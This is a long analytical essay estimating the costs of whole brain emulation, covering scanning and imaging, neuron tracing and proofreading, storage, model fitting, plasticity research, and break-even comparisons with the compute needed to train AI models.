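An electron microscope can easily resolve the gap between two neurons at a synapse, which is 20 to 30 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) wide. But most electron microscopes need the tissue cut into sections about 30 to 40 nm thick. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, estimate that one slicing machine could cut about 4,000 sections a day, each three millimetres square. A human brain would yield about 3.3 billion of these sections, and 200 machines would need more than 11 years to cut them. A torn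 or missing section leaves a gap in every nerve fibre that passed through it.

Light microscopes are cheaper, but they can't separate details less than about 250 nm apart. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by making the tissue bigger. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches it evenly, usually to between 4 and 16 times its original width and sometimes to 24 times or more. The process takes four or five days and needs little special equipment.

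A human brain expanded to 24 times its width, however, would be more than 3.5 metres long and fill nearly 17 cubic metres. Technicians would have to cut it up before or after expanding it, and Collins and colleagues found no reliable method for either. Cutting the brain into millimetre cubes before expansion would make 1.2 million blocks. If each block needed an hour and a half of handling, the work would take about 900 person-years, which is little compared with the labour of checking the finished map.

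In expanded tissue, technicians can also mark particular proteins with fluorescent antibodies. This can show which receptors a synapse has, while electron microscopes show its shape but little about its molecules. Modellers need some of this molecular information to work out how each synapse behaves. Technicians have to image the tissue again for each round of staining, so ten rounds take about ten times as much microscope time as one.

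### Imaging the tissue

The cost of imaging depends mainly on the number of voxels, which are three-dimensional pixels. Halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number by eight. With voxels 10 nm wide, a human brain has 1.2 × 10^21 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect one of the fastest electron microscopes, which scans with 91 beams at once, to average 100 to 200 million voxels per second after allowing for downtime. At the higher speed, one microscope would need:

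1.2 × 10^21 voxels ÷ (2 × 10^8 voxels/s) = 6 × 10^12 s, or about 190,000 years

A project could therefore use 190,000 microscopes for a year, or 38,000 for five years.

Collins and colleagues used the speeds of three other electron microscope systems to estimate that a scan would take between 333,333 and 3.6 million microscope-years. The lowest figure is for a system at Princeton, which they seem to have assumed would run continuously. Its builders expected it to run 65% of the time, which raises the figure to about 490,000.

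Mouse projects also suggest that 190,000 is optimistic. One led by the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take roughly 500,000 to 600,000 microscope-years.

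Expansion microscopy can also produce images good enough for tracing neurons. One such method, LICONN, took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with an ordinary light microscope. At that rate, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain.

The slow part of LICONN is the microscope. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels per second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. If a microscope could image LICONN's tissue at that speed, scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

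The table shows the microscope cost per human brain, assuming each microscope lasts five years and always has brain tissue to scan. The price of LICONN's microscope is an assumption.

| Method | Microscope-years | Price of one microscope | Cost of microscopes per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, Princeton system | 490,000 | $500,000 | $49 billion |
| Electron, an older system of six microscopes | 3.6 million | $250,000 | $180 billion |
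| Electron, 61 beams | 1.05 million | $4 million | $840 billion |
| Electron, 91 beams | 190,000 | $4 million to $10 million | $150 billion to $380 billion |
| Expansion, as demonstrated | 900,000 | $300,000 | $54 billion |
| Expansion with ExA-SPIM's speed, never built | 16,000 | $250,000 | $0.8 billion |

Maintaining an electron microscope for three to five years costs about as much as buying it, which brings the total for the Princeton system to about $100 billion. That is a reasonable estimate for electron microscopy, though near the low end. Zanichelli and colleagues give running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour for existing facilities. At those rates, 190,000 microscope-years would cost between $1.7 trillion and $8 trillion, so the lower estimates depend on a large scanning factory being far more efficient than today's laboratories.

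To finish a scan in one year at ExA-SPIM's speed, a project would have to buy 16,000 microscopes for about $4 billion. It could then use them on other brains.

Nobody has combined LICONN's tissue preparation with optics that fast, and ExA-SPIM's current resolution is too low. Its voxels are at best 1,000 nm wide and 2,500 nm deep. Expanding the tissue 24-fold would make them equivalent to about 42 by 42 by 104 nm in the original brain, which Collins and colleagues consider too coarse. Reaching the 13 nm width they recommend would take nearly 80-fold expansion, or finer optics that work at the same speed.

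Collins and colleagues considered three other hypothetical combinations of expansion and fast light microscopes, which would take 11,363, 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years. The lowest figure is for a microscope that has imaged part of a mouse brain expanded to twice its original width, and assumes that the method would work as well at 4.5 times. An estimate of 16,000 microscope-years is therefore possible but optimistic, and the true figure could easily be twenty times higher.

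X-rays may eventually offer a third method. They can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so the brain would need much less slicing, and researchers have already used them to see individual synapses. But the work requires a large particle accelerator called a synchrotron, and demand for time on the existing ones far exceeds what is available. Collins and colleagues recommend exploring X-rays before anyone spends heavily on a human connectome.

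### Tracing the neurons

Software then has to work out which voxels belong to which neuron, a task called segmentation. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, passes through 50,000 images per millimetre if the images are 20 nm apart, and a single error can attach the rest of the axon to the wrong cell. People therefore have to proofread the result, which has been the most expensive step.

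For the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, researchers traced 300 neurons by hand at an estimated $16,500 each. In recent work on zebrafish larvae, the cost had fallen to roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

Mammalian neurons can be much harder to trace. Proofreading the nearby branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at the $10 an hour that some outsourced proofreaders cost. Most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, so multiplying $400 by the brain's 86 billion neurons would overestimate the total cost. But people have proofread very few human neurons. The cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and only about 100 had been fully proofread when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

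Mapping a male fly's central nervous system took 44 person-years for 166,700 neurons, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron. The map of a female fly's brain, finished in 2024, had about 140,000 neurons and took an estimated 33 person-years of proofreading, or about 28 minutes per neuron, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. Labour per neuron doesn't seem to have fallen between the two maps, although they covered different tissue and the labour may have been counted differently.

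Proofreading every neuron in a human brain at 32 minutes each would take about 23 million person-years. Software could save much of this work. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on corrections that people had already made and tested on the male fly. For one proofreading task, the model would have given 90% of the benefit for 20% of the cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, work that would have taken a person four years.

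### What a mouse would cost

In 2023 Wellcome, a British medical charity, published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. It estimates that manual proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the plan estimates that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

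Based on these figures, a year of proofreading costs between $70,000 and $210,000. At $10 an hour it would cost about $20,000, so some of the difference between published estimates comes from different wage assumptions.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, could save far more money than cheap labour would. It generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then uses a larger area to assess whether each result has a plausible shape. Its developers reported that PATHFINDER lets a proofreader check 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

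Dividing Wellcome's proofreading costs by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million for a mouse. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same cost per neuron its proofreading would cost $100 billion to $300 billion. Schons's figure for PATHFINDER's speed, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, gives a similar estimate. If each of those hours needs a human proofreader, a human brain would take 18 billion hours, which would cost $180 billion at $10 an hour.

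Even an 84-fold gain would therefore leave proofreading at least as expensive as the cheaper kinds of electron microscopy, and far more expensive than imaging with the light microscopes researchers hope to build. PATHFINDER's result came from unusually good images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it needs testing on other kinds of images. Schons calculates that the whole process would have to cost one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost about a billion dollars.

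A different approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works with simple light microscopes. Viruses deliver genes that make each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 proteins. After staining, the combination works like a barcode that lets software match two pieces of a neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. In part of a mouse's hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

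Barcoding would be harder to use on a person. Neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so the person would need a gene treatment some time before the scan. The treatment would have to reach nearly all brain cells to produce a wiring map, but a promising virus that doctors could inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of them.

With expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER, Schons now thinks a whole mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, though elsewhere the same essay gives the cost of the first one as "low hundreds of millions". Either figure would be a tiny fraction of Wellcome's estimate. The projects under way are smaller. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health committed $150 million over five years to 11 projects to map brain connections, including the Allen Institute's. Another of the 11, led from Harvard, set out to map 10 cubic millimetres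 of mouse hippocampus for $33 million. It seems to have lost support when the agency's priorities changed in 2025, but the technical work appears to be continuing.

Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fly map. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock now wants to image smaller samples, rather than bigger brains, for researchers who have no access to such microscopes.

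### Storage and computing

At one byte per 10 nm voxel, the raw images of a human brain take up about 1.2 × 10^21 bytes. The emulation needs only a few petabytes, several hundred thousand times less. Most of the image data is detail the emulation would leave out, such as the exact shape of every cell membrane.

Collins and colleagues estimate storage costs of about $2.3 billion for voxels 18 nm wide, using hard disks at $11 per terabyte. At 10 nm, the same disks would cost $13 billion. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace. Compressing the scan that much would cut the $13 billion to about $100 million, not counting backups. It would also make the data possible to move. Without compression, a one-year scan at two bytes per voxel would produce about 600 terabits per second.

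Segmentation costs are much less certain. Every million FLOP the software uses per voxel adds 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for the whole brain, twelve times the computation of a 10^26 FLOP training run. That much computation costs about $1.7 billion on rented H100s. A project could therefore skip training and still need a great deal of AI computing to segment the scan.

An older estimate, from the non-profit research organisation E11 Bio (2024), is far higher. It adapted Wellcome's figures and put the cost of aligning and segmenting the images of one mouse brain at $800 million. Scaling this up by volume gives $1.9 trillion for a human brain, enough to pay for about a billion FLOP per voxel on rented H100s. Collins and colleagues declined to estimate the computing needed for fully automatic tracing, because no software could yet do it.

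### How a scan differs from a training run

If segmentation is cheap, a human scan with electron microscopes and PATHFINDER would cost roughly $200 billion to $400 billion. If the faster light microscopes work and software does nearly all the proofreading, a scan might cost less than $10 billion. Schons extrapolates from mice to about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one, assuming software does most of the proofreading.

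Later scans are cheaper because the project already owns the microscopes, but each one still needs new tissue preparation, imaging, tracing and storage. A developer can train one model on both law and medicine, but an employer who wants an emulated lawyer and an emulated surgeon must pay for a second scan or for retraining.

Training costs fall as chips and algorithms improve. The same improvements would make tracing cheaper, but they wouldn't directly affect slicing, staining or imaging. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much, because chemistry and physics determine how long many steps take. A project with more money could process more blocks at once, but each block would still spend days in its gel.

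Scanning also destroys the brain, so researchers must first record any activity they need from the living person. Afterwards, they can't test how a particular neuron responds or compare the emulation with the original on a new task.

A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved set of weights and try again with the same data. A scanning project has fewer ways to recover. If its images are good but its software is poor, it can trace the images again later, which is one reason to keep the raw data. Some electron microscopists keep their sections on tape and can image parts of them again. Other methods destroy each layer as they go, by cutting it away, milling it away or, in one kind of light microscopy, dissolving it. If the tissue is gone and the project never measured a protein that turns out to matter, it can't measure that protein in the same tissue later, however much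 it spends.

Engineers can reduce this risk by practising on animals and by measuring more proteins than they expect to need. Practice is fairly cheap by comparison. Schons expects later mouse connectomes to cost tens of millions of dollars each, so thirty might cost around a billion. Measuring more proteins in the human brain costs more because it adds rounds of staining and imaging. Recording 30 colours instead of one would also produce 30 times as much data.

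Combining data from many people would make a failed scan less serious, since data from one brain could fill gaps in another's. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic brains made this way. But a generic brain might not contain any one donor's legal or surgical training, and it would then have to learn a profession.

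## How much fitting and training does an emulation still need?

Running a connectome also requires a functional model, the equations and parameters that describe how each neuron and synapse behaves. The wiring leaves out, among other things, how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes to arrive, and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Engineers have to measure these values, infer them from something visible in the scan, or fit them by adjusting them until the model behaves as it should.

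Zanichelli and colleagues call fitting "potentially resource-intensive" but don't estimate how many resources it needs, which depends on the model, the data and the method. Modellers used to adjust a few parameters by hand until the simulated voltages looked right. Later they turned to genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and recombine the best parameter sets found so far. Some recent simulators use gradient descent, as AI developers do.

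A simple model may need hardly any fitting. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain using identical neurons. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Activating the model's sugar-tasting neurons set off its feeding circuit. But Mineault points out that flies all have very similar brains and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends heavily on learning.

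### Fitting a fly's visual system

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of a fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome gave them the wiring of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1.5 million connections. In their model, each neuron's voltage V changes according to

τ · dV/dt = −V + V_rest + signals from other neurons + light (in the photoreceptors)

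signal = α × sign × number of synapses × f(sender's voltage)

Here f is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The connectome supplied the number of synapses, and neurotransmitter data showed whether each signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The unknowns were how slowly a neuron reacts (τ), its resting voltage (V_rest) and the strength of a single synapse (α). Neurons of the same type had the same τ and V_rest, and all connections between the same two types had the same α.

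Each row of the table adds an assumption to the ones above it. A column of neurons is the group that serves one facet of the eye.

| Assumption | Unknown parameters |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| The same wiring repeats across the whole eye | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only types that connect in the connectome connect in the model | 55,185 |
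| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

Lappalainen and colleagues found the 734 parameters by training the model to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. A small decoding network converted the activity of the model's neurons into speeds and directions. This network received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. They used no recordings of neural activity to fit the model, so all the published recordings were available for testing.

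The researchers repeated the fit 50 times and compared the ten best models with results from 26 experimental studies. The models' median prediction was right for all 32 cell types known to respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening. The models also correctly identified two well-known groups of neurons as motion detectors. With the same wiring but random parameters, predictions for brightening and darkening were still accurate, but those for direction of motion were poor. Trained models also did poorly with only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells.

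Training on a task can also give the wrong answer. One type of motion detector responds to upward movement, but the 50 models fell into three groups, only one of which reproduced this. The average error on the film clips was 5.297 for models in which the cell preferred upward movement, 5.316 for those in which it preferred downward movement, and 5.357 for those in which it had no preference. A model could therefore get the direction backwards and do less than half a percent worse on the task. Keeping only the models that matched the known preference of this one cell type also corrected two of the types that feed into it, so a few recordings can rule out many wrong fits.

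To test how far wiring determines activity, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They then trained other networks with the same wiring and checked whether matching neurons behaved alike. When the networks had 10% of all possible connections, the median correlation between matching neurons was 0.85. At 80% it was 0.38, because denser wiring allows more ways to do the same task. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. A human brain has about one in 40 million of the possible connections between its neurons. That sparsity is encouraging, but these small networks had none of the feedback loops found in brains.

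Neuroscientists still disagree about how much a brain's structure reveals about its function. Sebastian Seung, who worked on the first complete connectome of an adult fly, told The Transmitter that such models are the start of a field of "connectome-based brain simulation."

### Reading strength from size

Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all synapses between the same two cell types were equally strong. In an emulation of a person, that assumption would erase much of what the person has learned, so the strength of each synapse has to be estimated separately. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues showed that a synapse's size is a useful guide to its strength. According to the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, they inserted electrodes into pairs of neighbouring neurons in slices of mouse brain, made one neuron fire and measured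 the response in the other. They then located the synapses between the two neurons under an electron microscope and found that larger synapses produced stronger signals.

A scan detailed enough to trace neurons already shows the size of the synapses, so engineers could estimate synapse strengths without imaging the brain again. They would first need similar experiments on many other kinds of synapse, since this result comes from one area of the mouse cortex. They may also need more than one number per synapse, because Holler and colleagues found that a synapse has several sites that can release neurotransmitter at once. The usual view had been that a synapse releases a single packet.

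### What might fitting a human brain cost?

The fly models worked after about 250,000 training steps. Each step used four 0.79-second clips, for a total of 220 hours of simulated vision per model. At 50 time steps per simulated second and 6 FLOP per connection per time step, computing the connections took about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. The decoding network probably took several times as much, so all 50 fits together would have taken around 10^17 FLOP, a billionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

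A human brain model costs far more to run. Fitting it costs three or four times as much per simulated hour as running it, because fitting adds a backward pass, as AI training does. The backward pass uses the earlier states of every neuron, and storing these for a 0.79-second clip would take about 54 petabytes, ten times the memory of the emulation. The computer can instead save occasional snapshots and recompute the rest, but this adds roughly one more forward pass. If running the model costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, fitting it to 220 hours of activity would cost between $13 million and $70 million.

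Fitting an emulation of a human brain would probably take more than 220 hours of activity, which was enough to find only 734 parameters. If a human brain has 3,000 types of neuron and each type connects to 100 others, it would have 306,000 parameters counted in the same way, about 400 times as many. If the amount of activity had to grow in proportion, the fit would cost $5 billion to $30 billion, as much as some of the cheaper scans might. Nobody knows whether the activity would have to grow that much, and modellers could save a great deal by fitting one cell type or region at a time.

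The human case is harder, partly because most human neurons fire spikes, unlike many in the fly's visual system, and the sudden reset after each spike makes gradient descent difficult to use. Recordings are also scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to be able to map much larger brains than they can record cell by cell. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, predicting activity well with a purely data-driven model might take almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

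Modellers also have to choose what to train on. Legal work would be bad training data for an emulated lawyer, because enough of it could teach the model law even if the scan had captured none. It would be better to fit the model to neural recordings and ordinary perception, and save the legal questions for the test. If the model could answer them, its knowledge of law must have come from the scan. The project would be paying for machine learning on very expensive hardware if the model first needed training on thousands of cases.

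### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest and describes a combination of existing parts: Shiu's brain model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections; Lappalainen's model of the visual system; and a virtual body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

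Much of the skill of Eon's simulated fly comes from outside the connectome. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon's model uses only a handful. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, turn these commands into steps. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The visual system runs but has little influence on the simulated fly's behavior. Plasticity and learning are "largely missing", so the simulated fly forms no lasting memories and won't find the food any faster the second time.

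In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind the visual model, doubts that the result depends on the fly's wiring and says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. The article says Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's own account mentions only imitation learning. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

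Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington tested a more extreme combination in *The digital sphinx*. When they connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning to train a network between the two, the fly walked. Reviewers noted that the worm's wiring may have helped, since worms also move rhythmically, and said the team should have repeated the test with random or shuffled wiring.

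Hobbyists had a similar problem after the release of the male fly connectome in 2026. One of them made a virtual fly play Beat Saber, a video game in which players slice blocks in time to music, but it could play only the track it had trained on. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies".

An emulated lawyer would need an interface too. It would turn text into the signals that eyes send to the brain, and turn the brain's signals to the hands into typing. If engineers trained that interface, the training would be part of the cost of the emulation. They would also have to check that the interface hadn't learned to do the lawyer's job.

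### Finding the rules of learning

Plasticity is probably the largest unknown in the functional model. To find out how synapses change, researchers need to follow the same ones over hours or days, but the microscopes that show enough detail work on dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues add that long-term changes involve complex chains of molecular reactions, which are hard to observe in living tissue.

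The rules may also have to be quite accurate. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment processing tolerates large errors. Learning seems more easily disrupted, since benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and lack of sleep impair memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might do well on its first day but become forgetful or erratic over the following months.

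One way to find the rules is to grow human neurons of a known type from stem cells, stimulate them in a particular way, wait, preserve them, and examine their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature. Each measurement costs perhaps $30 to $100 in materials and microscope time, and captures only one moment because the examination destroys the cell.

Testing 1,000 types of neuron with ten patterns of stimulation, ten chemical environments and ten waiting times would take a million measurements and cost about $100 million. Repeating each measurement a hundred times would raise the cost to between $5 billion and $10 billion, and nobody knows how many measurements would be enough.

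The alternative is to calculate the rules from the behaviour of molecules. A dendritic spine is the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse forms. Simulating ten seconds of one reaction chain in a single spine, with about 1,000 molecules, takes roughly 2,400 processor-core-hours. Learning takes minutes to hours, which multiplies the work by 100 to 1,000, and including the other relevant molecules multiplies it by another 10 to 100. On graphics chips, one simulated measurement might then take between 10,000 and a million H100-hours. At the speed these chips reach in AI training, that is 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Molecular simulations would probably run more slowly, so the same number of H100-hours could involve several times fewer operations.

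| Measurements | Laboratory cost | FLOP if simulated | Cost if simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | $5 million | 10^26 to 10^28 | $200 million to $20 billion |
| 10^6 | $100 million | 10^28 to 10^30 | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
| 10^8 | $5 billion to $10 billion | 10^30 to 10^32 | $2 trillion to $200 trillion |

A million simulated measurements would take 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP, which is 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as a 10^26 FLOP training run. Even the low end equals the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. A project that copied a brain to avoid training could therefore use as much computation finding out how brains learn as it would have used on training.

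Laboratory work is cheaper for now, but the comparison somewhat understates the value of simulation. A simulation records every molecule throughout the process, so it might replace 10 to 100 laboratory measurements. Better algorithms could also make simulation much cheaper, but they can't make neurons mature faster.

Gradient descent may help here too. It has recovered a simple plasticity rule from simulated neural activity, but it went wrong when the data were very noisy and covered too few neurons. Recordings from human brains usually have both problems.

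### What each new person adds

Researchers should be able to reuse the models of each cell type, the relation between a synapse's size and its strength, and the rules of plasticity for every later brain. If all this research cost $10 billion and engineers emulated a hundred people, it would cost $100 million per person.

Some of the work would have to be repeated for each person, because people differ in their genes as well as their wiring. A small variation in one protein can affect how someone thinks or responds to a drug. If researchers had derived the rules by molecular simulation, they could rerun parts of the simulation with the person's proteins. If they had relied on laboratory measurements, they might have to repeat some of those measurements on neurons grown from the person's cells. Most individual differences probably lie in the wiring, so this should take much less work than finding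 the rules in the first place.

Each new emulation would also need adjusting as a whole, because small errors in billions of neurons can add up until the network falls silent or its activity grows out of control. Even in their fly model, Lappalainen and colleagues had to prevent this by penalising resting voltages that led to too little or too much activity. For a human emulation, 1,000 hours of test runs to make these adjustments would cost $20 million to $80 million.

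### Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation

Distillation is a machine-learning method in which developers train a smaller network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher were an emulation, the student would take less computing power to run, but developers would have to train it first. The student would probably count as a simulation rather than an emulation.

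Using an emulation as a teacher is expensive. Talking nonstop at 150 words a minute, it would take 11,000 hours to produce 100 million words, the most that teams in the BabyLM challenge may use. That would cost $220 million to $890 million. Producing the 20 trillion words that a leading language model might learn from would cost more than $40 trillion. A developer would therefore do better to start with an existing language model and use the emulation's words only to teach it the lawyer's judgement. That model has already had the training that emulation was supposed to avoid, though its developer may have paid for that training long before.

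Training on the emulation's internal activity could need far fewer hours, because that activity provides much more data per second than speech does. If each neuron spikes once per second, the emulation produces 86 billion spikes in the time it takes to say two or three words. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a replacement for each region on that region's inputs and outputs. Nobody has shown that this would work for a whole brain.

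A few seconds of behaviour are probably much easier to imitate than the way a person's memories and opinions develop over a year. Even one example of that development would require the emulation to live through a year, which would cost $175 million to $700 million at human speed.

If distillation worked, each hour of the student's work could save almost the entire cost of running the emulation for an hour. A student that needed Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, mostly for the dense multiplication that AI chips do well, could run on two or three H100s for about $5 an hour. Leaving aside the cost of training the student, running the teacher for 11,000 hours would pay for itself after about 11,000 hours of the student's work.

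### Teaching an emulation a new skill

An emulation with working plasticity could also learn as people do, by studying and practising. If the emulated lawyer needed 10,000 hours to become a surgeon, the computer would cost between $200 million and $800 million, compared with about $140 million for a 10^26 FLOP training run. If the emulation also had to sleep eight hours a day, the cost would rise by half. Learning this way would still be far cheaper than scanning a surgeon at the prices Schons expects for later human connectomes. But the result would depend heavily on how accurate the plasticity rules were, since errors would have more than a year to build up.

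Running the emulation faster would help only up to a point. At three times human speed, about the most that 38,000 H100s might manage, the 10,000 hours would take nearly five months instead of 14. Even with faster memory, these chips couldn't reach ten times human speed, because each update of the neurons would have to finish in 10 microseconds and the arithmetic alone takes about 12.

Every copy that engineers make afterwards will also be a surgeon, as in the economy of copied workers that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*. Once the copies have worked a million hours in total, the 10,000 hours of study add only 1% to the cost of each hour worked.

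Updating the copies is harder. If someone finds a better way of operating, each copy could learn it separately, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Or one copy could learn it and replace the others, but that would lose anything the others had learned about their own patients and not written down.

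## When does skipping training make an emulation cheaper?

Suppose a buyer wants h copy-hours of work and has to pay for everything from the start. The total is T + h·m for a trained network and S + h·e for an emulation, where T is the cost of training, S the cost of scanning and modelling, and m and e the costs of running one copy for an hour. Setting the totals equal and solving for h gives the break-even point:

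h = (T − S) ÷ (e − m)

The buyer saves T − S by skipping training, then pays e − m extra for every hour of work. Emulation is therefore cheaper overall only if the buyer needs fewer than (T − S)/(e − m) hours of work.

| | Emulation costs more per hour | Emulation costs less per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and modelling cost more than training | Never cheaper | Cheaper after the break-even point |
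| Scanning and modelling cost less than training | Cheaper up to the break-even point | Always cheaper |

Present estimates put e thousands of times above m, so the right-hand column applies only if emulations become far cheaper to run.

### Putting in the numbers

For S, we use $4 billion, the price of enough fast light microscopes to scan a brain in a year. This is optimistic, because nobody has built such microscopes with the necessary resolution. It also excludes the cost of tracing and modelling. For e, we use $40,000 an hour, the rent of 20,000 H100s. Training costs $140 million per 10^26 FLOP, counting only the final run. The trained system's hourly cost, m, is between one cent and several dollars, so we can ignore it.

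The calculation assumes that an hour of the trained system's work is worth as much as an hour of the emulation's. This assumption could be badly wrong without changing the result much. Their running costs would be equal only if the trained system, at $4 an hour, took 10,000 hours to do what the emulation does in one.

In the table, a copy-year is one copy running day and night for a year.

| Training requirement | Training cost | Emulation is cheaper for the first | The same if scanning were free |
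|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, one human upbringing | $1.4 million | Never cheaper | 35 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP, more than most Claude models of 2026 took | $140 million | Never cheaper | 145 days |
| 10^28 FLOP, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor | $14 billion | 28 copy-years | 40 copy-years |
| 10^31 FLOP, her median for short horizons | $14 trillion | 40,000 copy-years | 40,000 copy-years |
| 10^32 FLOP | $140 trillion | 400,000 copy-years | 400,000 copy-years |
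| 10^41 FLOP, the evolution anchor | $1.4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^14 copy-years | 4 × 10^14 copy-years |

Scanning alone costs less than training only if training takes more than about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Even then, heavy use soon cancels the saving. If training takes 10^28 FLOP, a firm running a thousand emulated lawyers would use up the saving in less than eleven days.

The second row is about right for any work that the Claude models of 2026 already do as well as a person. For work that no model can yet do, T is unknown, and the lower rows are guesses at its value.

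If training takes 10^41 FLOP, an emulation is cheaper for any imaginable use, since eight billion copies could work for 50,000 years before reaching the break-even point. But that training would cost about a billion years of the world's economic output, so nobody would have a trained system to compare the emulation with.

Much the same is true if training takes 10^32 FLOP. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, uses a published forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. Training on all of them would take about 200 years. The same chips could run 2,000 emulations, which would also need 200 years to complete 400,000 copy-years of work. Emulations would then be the cheaper digital workers, but there would be very few of them.

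### Cannell's parity test

In the workshop talk *WBE* (2023), Jacob Cannell gave two motives for emulating brains, which were to let a person live on and to put the copies to work. Cannell argued that emulation is economically viable only if its total cost is no higher than that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Cannell divided the cost of an emulation into scanning, imaging and running, and focused on comparing the cost of imaging with that of training an AGI.

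That comparison is between most of S and T. It is a sensible place to start, because a project that fails it can be cheaper only if emulations also cost less to run. A project that passes can still fail the full test, because running costs can use up the savings. At 10^28 FLOP, the $4 billion scan is $10 billion cheaper than training, but running one copy for 28 years also costs $10 billion.

The test also gets harder to pass once somebody has trained a suitable model. The developer has already spent T and can't recover it by switching to emulations, so the model's next hour of work costs only m. An emulation project starting then would still have to pay S, and it would have to beat m alone.

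### Changing the fixed costs

The next table shows how long an emulation stays cheaper when one input changes at a time. Figures are in copy-years unless marked as days.

| Change | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 28 | 40,000 |
| Scanning costs $100 million | 42 days | 40 | 40,000 |
| Scanning costs $100 billion | Never | Never | 40,000 |
| Modelling adds $10 billion | Never | Never | 40,000 |
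| The buyer wants 100 different people, at $20 billion each | Never | Never | 34,000 |
| Developing the network costs ten times its final training run | Never | 390 | 400,000 |
| An emulation costs $5 an hour to run, and the network 16 cents | Never | 240,000 | 330 million |

If training takes 10^31 FLOP, the price of a scan hardly matters. If it takes 10^26 FLOP, the only change that helps emulation is a $100 million scan, and the advantage lasts for only six weeks of one copy's work. Between those values, the result depends on the details. The scanning prices in the table range over three orders of magnitude, whereas the two biological totals for T are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Most of the disagreement about whether emulation is cheaper is therefore about how much compute it takes to train a network.

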